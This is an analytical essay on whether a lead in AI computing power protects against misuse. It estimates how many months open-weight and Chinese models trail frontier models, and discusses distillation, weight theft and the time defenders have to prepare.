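Specialized models are also an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 around the same time. At a typical 2021 price of 10^17 operations per dollar, the computing for that training run would have cost about $1,000, although the research behind it cost far more. Pilz and colleagues warn that biological design tools of this kind could help someone develop a weapon. A lead in compute gives little protection against models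 this cheap to train.

### A worked example

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a capability costs $9 billion to train today, and the cost falls threefold every year. After *t* years, it costs

$9 billion ÷ 3^*t*

An actor with $1 billion can afford it after two years, once the cost has fallen ninefold. An actor with $100 million has to wait about 4.1 years for the cost to fall ninetyfold, and one with $1 million has to wait about 8.3 years.

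Meanwhile, if the leader keeps spending $9 billion, after two years it can train a model that would have cost $81 billion at the start. By the time the actor with $100 million reaches the original capability, the leader can train a model that would have cost about $810 billion. In practice, leaders have also raised their budgets. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023.

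More generally, the follower's delay is

years behind = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

The delay grows with the logarithm of the spending ratio, so longer delays quickly become expensive. In the example, outspending someone ninefold delays them by two years, while a four-year delay requires outspending them 81-fold. The delay is also sensitive to how fast costs fall, which the leader may not control.

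The threefold rate lies between two published estimates. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so costs fall about 3.9-fold a year. At that rate, the two larger followers would wait 1.6 and 3.3 years.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower progress when they trained small models themselves. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, algorithms and data together improved efficiency slightly less than twofold a year. With Gundlach and colleagues' figure for hardware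 included, costs fall about 2.6-fold a year.

Part of the difference may come from model size. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes evidence that many algorithmic advances save proportionally more computation in larger training runs. If so, small developers benefit less than large ones from the same discoveries and wait longer than the simple formula predicts.

### Ceilings and diminishing returns

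On some tasks, better performance is worth nothing. Programs for reading handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending a billion dollars on a better one would be pointless. When a task has a ceiling like this, the leader stops gaining, but the access effect continues and everyone else catches up.

Even without a ceiling, each extra dollar may bring a smaller improvement than the last. Gundlach and colleagues, who work at MIT, study this using loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. They take a formula from earlier research on the best use of *C* computing operations:

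loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can remove the 1.7. Using ten times as much compute reduces the rest by only 30%.

They then compare two developers that both start with $1,000. The first always spends that amount on each new model, so it benefits only from better chips and algorithms. The second also increases its budget about 3.6-fold every year. The gap in loss widens at first because the second developer has far more compute. Under the formula, the gap peaks after a little over three years, then shrinks because the second developer has already made most of the improvements available. After ten years, the second developer's budget is more than 300,000 times larger than the first's, but the gap is less than half its peak.

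The timing is much less certain than the shape of the curve. With an older estimate of how loss responds to compute, the gap peaks only after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues also looked at real models, and found that scores on a broad knowledge test had converged between the best models overall and the best ones that cost users between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens (word fragments). But when they compared models by size, which is closer to comparing training budgets, the gap looked constant or growing. They describe those data as inconclusive.

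Models with similar loss can also differ greatly in ability. Gundlach and colleagues point out that very little ordinary text involves arithmetic, so learning arithmetic barely changes a model's loss. They are also unsure that their conclusions apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training rewards its successes. A model trained this way can do more than imitate human text, so it can exceed the limits that flatten the curve.

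Fogelson and colleagues, including all three researchers from the earlier MIT study, show that whether small developers catch up with the leader depends on what one measures. If a measure has an upper limit, like the percentage of questions answered correctly, the gap must eventually close, provided everyone's effective compute keeps growing exponentially. If it has no upper limit, then under fairly mild conditions the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm grows extremely slowly, rising only from 3.8 to 4.1 as compute increases from 10^20 to 10^27 operations. Many useful measures grow faster, so the leader can stay ahead on them indefinitely.

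When a single mistake ruins a task, a small difference in accuracy can make a large difference to how long a task a model can complete. A model that fails on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, while one that fails on 0.1% has the same chance at about 693. If both error rates fall a hundredfold, the models' accuracy per step differs by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But at the same odds, the weaker model can now complete about 6,900 steps and the stronger one about 69,000, so the gap between them has grown a hundredfold.

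How much a lead in compute helps against misuse depends on the type of harm. Fogelson and colleagues think that some harms depend mostly on crossing a threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Once a cheap model can do this, the leader's ability to do it better is of limited comfort. Other harms depend on quantities with no obvious limit, like the number of targets someone can attack or how quickly they adapt to a defender, and the leader's extra compute may remain useful against these.

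### Running the same model on more chips

Pilz and colleagues' formula describes training, but Zuckerberg's version of the argument depends on inference, where defenders run the same models on more chips.

Returns diminish here too, at least on a single task. Suppose a model makes *k* attempts at a problem and a checker can recognize a correct answer. Fogelson and colleagues report that the logarithm of the success rate is often close to *a* × *k*^*b*, where *a* and *b* are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task. For example, if *a* = −2 and *b* = −0.5, one attempt succeeds 14% of the time, a hundred attempts 82% and ten thousand attempts 98%. The first hundredfold increase in compute adds 68 percentage points, but the second adds only 16.

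A defender with a thousand times an attacker's compute shouldn't expect to be a thousand times better at any one problem, but it can work on many more problems at once. Pilz and colleagues think this could give large investors a substantial advantage even where better training no longer helps.

### What released models show

Compute explained most of the progress at the frontier up to early 2025, according to Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected data on the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and on the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They then estimated how much of each score came from compute, advances shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods and features of the individual model.

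Among models from the same developer and the same time, ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The top model at the end of the period studied had used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the one at the start. Compute accounted for 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals.

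Below the frontier, compute mattered less. The compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold among the ten major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Some companies were also much more efficient than others. Microsoft, which specialized in small models, got about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, though part of that advantage may have come from training on the output of larger models. Someone who wants last year's capability for a particular purpose can therefore use far less compute than the company that first achieved it.

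Pilz and colleagues caution that chips alone don't guarantee a powerful model, because large training runs are hard engineering projects, and that rich companies can attract the best researchers. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varied widely even within companies. After adjusting for developer and release period, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Skilled teams evidently produce inefficient models too, sometimes because they are experimenting or building for a special purpose.

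Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from each model's size and the amount of text it learned from, which leaves out most reinforcement learning. Their data also end in March 2025, just as developers were starting to use reinforcement learning much more heavily. Compute may still be just as important, but the study can't show how much each kind of compute contributes now.

Newer models are difficult to study in this way because developers disclose little about them. Our World in Data, a research publication that visualizes Epoch AI's records, reported on 2 December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable AI models in Epoch AI's database had no figure for training compute. Many of the newest leading models lack one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the highest known figure, about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, more than nine million times AlphaFold's. The training compute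 of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

The seven highest figures all belong to models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic may train its models with as much compute but not have released enough information for an estimate.

We can still compare developers' total compute with the strength of their models. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had the third most compute, behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. The index combines the results of many tests into one scale. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2.

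This is weak evidence against a link between compute and capability. OpenAI had only about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, and the two estimates' uncertainty ranges overlap. In the worked example, a 1.5-fold advantage gives a lead of about four months, which one good or bad research decision could cancel out. A company's total also includes the chips that serve its customers, so the company with more chips may not use more of them for its best model. Holdings also changed during 2026, partly through Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, so Anthropic may no longer have been third when it trained Fable 5.2.

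Timing may explain part of Anthropic's rise. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company's scores on the Epoch index separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have benefited from the same advance in large-scale reinforcement learning about a year later. If so, a company's ranking can change depending on when it adopts a method, even if its share of the world's chips stays the same.

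Compute is a much better guide to which AI is stronger when the difference in compute is large. An organization with 1,000 H100e would have had less than a thousandth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. If both used the same share of their chips for training and training costs fell threefold a year, the organization would need nearly seven years to train an equivalent model. The premise is therefore reasonably secure for terrorist groups and ordinary criminals, as long as they have to train their own models. It is much less secure for a state that can assemble a tenth of the leader's compute.

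### Faster progress in software

In November 2026, OpenAI released data suggesting that its training had become much more effective. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers this prediction the main source of AI's intelligence and thinks other techniques mostly make use of it.

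Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper compares 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested each one on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

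A steady increase in compute would not produce this pattern. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, loss should fall more and more slowly even if compute grows exponentially. For loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute (which counts better algorithms as additional compute) would have to grow at least seven times as fast. If effective compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow more than 16,000-fold a year. Nobody is building chips or finding algorithms that quickly, so either the formula no longer fits or the earlier period was unusually slow.

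The second explanation has some support. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied that research and then used compute it had already accumulated. If so, much of the acceleration is a delayed effect of chips and ordinary research, and it could end once OpenAI has caught up.

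The measurement may also be partly responsible. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. He also observes that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's products improved enormously. Most of that improvement must have come from later stages of training and from reasoning.

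Two older OpenAI models show how much those later stages can add. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's own loss curve in December and also noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

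Reinforcement learning and long reasoning both need a lot of compute, so the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is consistent with chips still mattering. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on other measures around the time developers began using more of both, but not on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on that kind of task. Results depend on what developers train for as well as how much compute they use.

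The sevenfold acceleration in loss has not produced a similar jump in measured capability. METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures"). Models may differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work, which could explain why the trend breaks in loss but not in the Epoch index or another capability index. This is still a hypothesis, but the lack of a similar jump in capability is a good reason not to assume that AI in general is now improving seven times as fast.

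A more modest speedup seems likely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

How faster software progress affects a lead based on chips depends on who gets the new software. If everyone gets it, costs fall faster and followers catch up sooner. This table repeats the worked example, in which the leader has $9 billion, and adds a version in which costs fall tenfold a year.

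| Follower's budget | Years behind if costs fall threefold a year | Years behind if costs fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| $100 million | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| $1 million | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Here the leader has the same advantage in money and chips as before, but its lead in time is about half as long. Defenders therefore have about half as long to prepare for each new capability, even though the leader's models are also improving faster.

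A leader that keeps its discoveries secret can keep others from catching up for longer. Suppose it has a method that makes training five times cheaper, so that a capability it can train for $9 billion would cost anyone else $45 billion. If costs otherwise fall threefold a year, the actor with $1 billion needs about three and a half years instead of two to afford that capability. Such secrecy has become normal. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this information about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect secret advances to spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies.

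A lead based on secret training methods is easier to steal than one based on chips, because a thief or a departing employee can take the idea behind a method but not a data center. Chip controls would not help much if a state with plenty of compute stole the leader's methods.

Developing better software may itself require a lot of compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that AI has roughly doubled the speed of research and that a shortage of compute didn't prevent this. He takes this as evidence against the strongest claims that compute will be a bottleneck, but still finds it plausible that compute will limit progress later, especially if the best new algorithms work only in very large training runs. In that case, the companies with the most chips would also discover the most, and faster software progress would strengthen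 their lead. If AI could instead improve itself with little additional compute, a small organization might overtake them.

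## How soon do others match the leaders?

A lead in compute is useful only until others catch up. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released in February. Hacking ability that appeared in a leading closed model in February was therefore available to everyone by June, a capability lag of four months. On CAISI's tests as a whole, GLM-5.2 was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which makes the overall lag six months.

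Researchers usually estimate the lag by taking the score of the best open-weight model and finding when a closed model first reached it. The estimate depends heavily on which tests they use and how close two scores must be to count as equal.

### Four months, or ten

Measuring the lag for AI in general requires a common scale for many different tests. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one ability score and each test a difficulty, defined as the ability score a model would need to get 50% on it. Epoch fits the scores and difficulties together to match the recorded results as closely as possible, which lets it compare models that took different tests.

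In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for several weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

Epoch repeated the exercise for 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This doesn't show that open models are falling further behind, because Epoch calculated the two averages in slightly different ways and the interval around the earlier average includes four months.

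The estimated lag depends heavily on how Epoch defines "significantly." Epoch repeatedly resampled its test results and recalculated every model's score. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these trials, so a model that is probably a little worse can still pass. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. A rough check also supports the longer figure. The average gap in 2026 was 8 ECI points, and Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about seven months of progress.

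Researchers have studied hacking more closely than most AI abilities because of its obvious potential for misuse. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier on both beginner and expert tasks.

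AISI also tested the models on multi-step attacks in simulated computer networks. One is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model a little under seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and none has active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so its results may slightly underestimate them.

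AISI estimated an overall lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. Its *Open-weight models* lists Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model by then. The two organizations used different tests and different models, so the higher figure isn't good evidence that the lag grew over the summer.

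Open models lag closed ones the most on tests whose questions are secret. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. The lag was about four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions.

This is partly because developers can train their models on tasks that closely resemble a public test, and sometimes the questions end up in the training text. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, presumes that the leading Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do because they want to be seen close behind the best closed models, but he thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to this. The private figure may be too high, though, because testers often run Chinese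 models through other companies' services to keep their questions secret, and mistakes in setting up a model there can lower its score.

A model can look almost level with the frontier on one index and nearly half a year behind on another. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) examined Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the best American models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary calculation of its ECI score. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, on which Kimi K3 is especially strong.

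It is not clear whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and uses a fresh set of tests for each. It finds that in each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that began it. OpenAI's o1-preview began the era of reasoning models in September 2024, and an open model matched it after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, open models matched Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 in six.

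In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since. Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and Cloutier and colleagues chose their tests partly by taste. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on those tests, yet the researchers prefer Fable 5 for their own work. AISI's figures do suggest that the lag in hacking has shortened since 2025. For AI in general, the evidence suggests that open models have been four to ten months behind, and the lag is probably in the upper half of that range for work that doesn't resemble a public test.

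Many of these open models are too large for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which even at half a byte each would fill 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of about 18 H100 chips. A criminal could rent that many, but someone who wants to run a model privately on a single gaming graphics card has to wait longer for one that fits. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for such a card matched the frontier within a year.

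### Looking ahead instead of back

All of these lags are measured backward, from an open model to a closed one that already existed. A government preparing its defenses wants to know how long others will take to match what the leaders have today. The two figures are the same only if progress is steady, and it was not in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. AISI counts that model among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

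scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161 on the ECI, against about 155.5 for Kimi K3. Its arrival didn't change the backward-looking lag at all, because no open model was close to it. If Chinese models continue on their trend, they will reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was launched, with a 90% interval of about 9 to 14 months. Moonshot and Z.ai have each been improving faster than the overall Chinese trend, and on their own trends they would get there in late December 2026, after between eight and nine months. These projections assume that recent trends will continue, which they may not. But they show how a model can be only five months behind on the usual measure and still need the better part of a year to reach the current frontier.

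Measured lags are also too short, because researchers count from a model's release and the developer has the model before then. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch, and the public could not use a comparable model until Fable 5 came out in June. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after finishing GPT-4's training to release it. If a closed model is ready three months before its release, and an open model matches it four months after its release, the real lag is seven months.

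Some models are never released, which Epoch gives as one reason its estimate may be too low. Followers also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs for safety much more thoroughly, which could add another month to the lead. Governments benefit from this hidden part of the lead only if the developer tells them about the model or lets them use it.

The open-weight lag may be the wrong measure of how far a hostile state trails the leaders. A government can use its own country's best models even if their weights are unpublished, and those models may be ahead of the best open ones.

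### What a tenth of the compute should mean

The measured lags are surprisingly short given how unequally compute is distributed. The table below uses the previous section's formula to calculate how far behind a follower would be if cheaper training were its only way to catch up. The yearly rates at which training costs fall are assumed, because nobody has measured them precisely. They include the range of earlier estimates, 2.6-fold to 3.9-fold, and a much faster rate in case AI is speeding up research. The last column uses Parrack's estimate that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart.

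| Assumed yearly fall in training cost | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Lag with 1/3.5 of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 29 months | 16 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 14 months |
| 3.9-fold | 20 months | 11 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 6.5 months |

For a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, every figure for the lag is longer than the four to ten months that researchers have measured. Even for a developer with 1/3.5 of the leader's compute, only the tenfold rate gives a lag in that range.

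A tenfold gap in compute is realistic for some of the companies involved. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Epoch also estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for o1, although the o1 figure is speculative. R1 still matched o1-preview on several benchmarks after a little over four months.

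The formula also works in reverse, to show how much help followers must be getting. If costs fall threefold a year, a developer that is six months behind should have a little over half the leader's compute. If it has only a tenth, it must be getting nearly six times as much out of its compute as the formula implies. The factor is about seven for a four-month lag and about four for a ten-month lag.

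Followers appear to be getting something valuable from the leaders, though perhaps less than it seems. Public benchmarks overstate how good open models are, and leaders use many of their chips to serve customers instead of training the models being compared. But these factors can't easily explain the whole difference, especially in hacking, where government testers ran the tests themselves.

### Open release

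Terrorists, criminals and others with little compute of their own can get a strong model mainly by downloading one that someone else has trained and published. The actor with $1 million in the earlier example had to wait about eight years to train a leading model, but can download Z.ai's latest one as soon as Z.ai releases it. Anyone who can rent a few chips to run an openly released model is then only as far behind the leaders as the well-funded laboratory that trained it.

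The lag for small actors therefore depends on the decisions of a few companies, which sometimes reverse them. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1. Alibaba has lately shown signs of moving toward closed models, according to Epoch AI, and Meta has gone back and forth. If the leading Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their weights, the lag for criminals could grow a great deal within a year, while the lag for the Chinese government would stay the same.

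Developers can also delay a release. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to work on its safeguards because the model was so good at finding security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). That is short compared with a lag of six months.

Criminals can get a capability from Z.ai because Z.ai releases its models openly, but open release doesn't explain how Z.ai came within months of Anthropic with so little compute.

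### Distillation

The American government attributes this mostly to distillation, in which a developer sends questions or tasks to a stronger model, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this openly in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to improve one of Alibaba's models. Distillation appeals to companies with few chips because they pay for a difficult answer once and can then train on it as often as they like.

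On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Defense One, 2026). The agencies wrote in an advisory that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies also claimed that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop.

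Chinese officials have not accepted this account. In July, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It was open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier called similar accusations in an April White House memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

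Distillation is common and legal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and government records, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. There is little doubt that Chinese developers use distillation, but it is unclear how much of their progress it explains.

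A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security. American companies and officials have an interest in blaming distillation, because doing so supports the case for tighter controls, and Chinese developers have an interest in playing it down. Evidence that a company collected billions of tokens shows that it tried hard to distill a model, but not how much its own model improved.

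Ho reviews published experiments, including one in which DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's answers. A model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics test and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%, compared with 79.8% for R1. Distillation can therefore transfer most of a narrow skill to a somewhat smaller model, but much less of it to a very small one. On broader sets of tests, Ho finds patchy evidence that a developer using distillation needs several times less compute, though he doubts the reduction is as much as tenfold.

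Developers can probably get enough data for distillation. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But a model also needs its own trial and error to become good at long tasks, so developers that rely on distillation still have to pay for reinforcement learning. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has suggested that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

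A saving of several times is close to the unexplained four- to sevenfold advantage that the followers seem to have. Distillation could therefore account for much of the difference between the lag expected from compute and the lag researchers measure. It is plausibly the main reason, but the evidence is too thin to establish that, because both estimates are rough and better methods could produce the same saving.

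Suppose distillation lets a follower get the same results with a third of the compute, and training costs fall threefold a year. Ending distillation completely would then add a year to the follower's lag. That would be a large gain for any government relying on a lead, but it is probably an upper limit, because detection won't be perfect and followers would put more effort into other methods.

A developer can prevent distillation of its best model by not letting outsiders use it. Competitors need the model's answers to train on, so they can start distilling only once the model is released or someone gains unauthorized access. This is one reason that publicly releasing a frontier model helps competitors even when its weights stay secret.

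### Theft and unauthorized access

Stealing the weights of a closed model cuts the lag to almost nothing, because the thief skips the research and the training run and needs only enough chips to run the model. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued for open models partly on the grounds that most technology companies could not stop China from stealing closed ones.

RAND, an American research organization, proposed five levels of security for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A developer at the lowest level can keep out amateurs, while one at the highest could withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The measures needed for the highest level are expensive, slow to put in place, and make researchers' work harder, so a company in a close race has reasons to delay them. A company might therefore be well protected against criminals and still lose its weights to a foreign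 intelligence service.

Unauthorized access is less serious than theft but easier to achieve. In 2026, outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors, although Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organizations. Such intruders can use a model and collect its answers for distillation, but they don't get the weights, and the developer can shut them out once it notices. Protecting a lead therefore depends on the security of every organization with access. Giving defenders early access adds to the risk, because each hospital, bank or software company that receives a restricted model is another place where an intruder could get in.

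Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier cannot show how often models are stolen. A state that stole a frontier model would have every reason to use it quietly instead of releasing it, so the theft would not change the measured lag. The estimates cover only models the public can download, and a government should not treat them as evidence that nobody outside the leading developers has a better one.

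### Ideas and people

Followers can also copy the leaders' methods without using their models. Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which a frontier laboratory makes a research advance and pulls ahead with a new kind of model, then others work out what it did and build their own versions. Just knowing that something is possible often helps. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release despite limited information. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of o1, some of which used several times less training compute.

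Researchers who change jobs take methods with them, and some do so illegally. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios.

Ho doubts that copied ideas could make up for having a tenth of the compute. The leaders can also read Chinese papers and examine Chinese open models. Experienced staff more often have reason to move to the leaders than away from them. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could just copy what works.

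Copying also takes time. Ho assumes that a new training run lasts three months. A follower that learned everything about a new model on the day of its release would be at least three months behind, and longer if it had to experiment first. Yet Epoch's average lag for 2026 is only four months. Followers are probably developing the same methods in parallel rather than waiting for each release, and using what they learn from the leaders to improve models that are well under way.

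The leaders' advantage in compute may eventually outweigh all these routes. Ho thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centers on an enormous scale while export controls and limited chip production hold Chinese companies back. Chinese developers could reduce this disadvantage by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. If leaders also get large gains from using their own best models for research, the lag could grow even if the ratio of compute between leaders and followers stays the same.

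### Planning around a lead of months

In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Their usable head start is shorter than the lag, because officials must first learn what a model can do, decide who should have it, and get it to the people who maintain vulnerable systems. If that takes three months and open models catch up after six, defenders have three months to make repairs.

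Earlier access helps more than almost anything else a government could do in that time. If a developer finishes a model three months before release and an open model matches it six months after release, a government that hears about the model when training ends has nine months to act, and one that reads about it in the news has six. Governments would have longer with Mythos Preview if scaling01 is right that open models will take eight to fourteen months from its launch to match it.

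A few months can be enough to find and fix flaws in widely used software. It is much too short to replace old equipment in power stations or to prepare for a new virus, against which Amodei expects a defense to take years. A lead of this length only delays the arrival of a dangerous capability. After that, the capability is permanently available to anyone with enough chips to run the model. Each new generation of models then gives defenders another few months to prepare, whether or not they have finished dealing with the last one.

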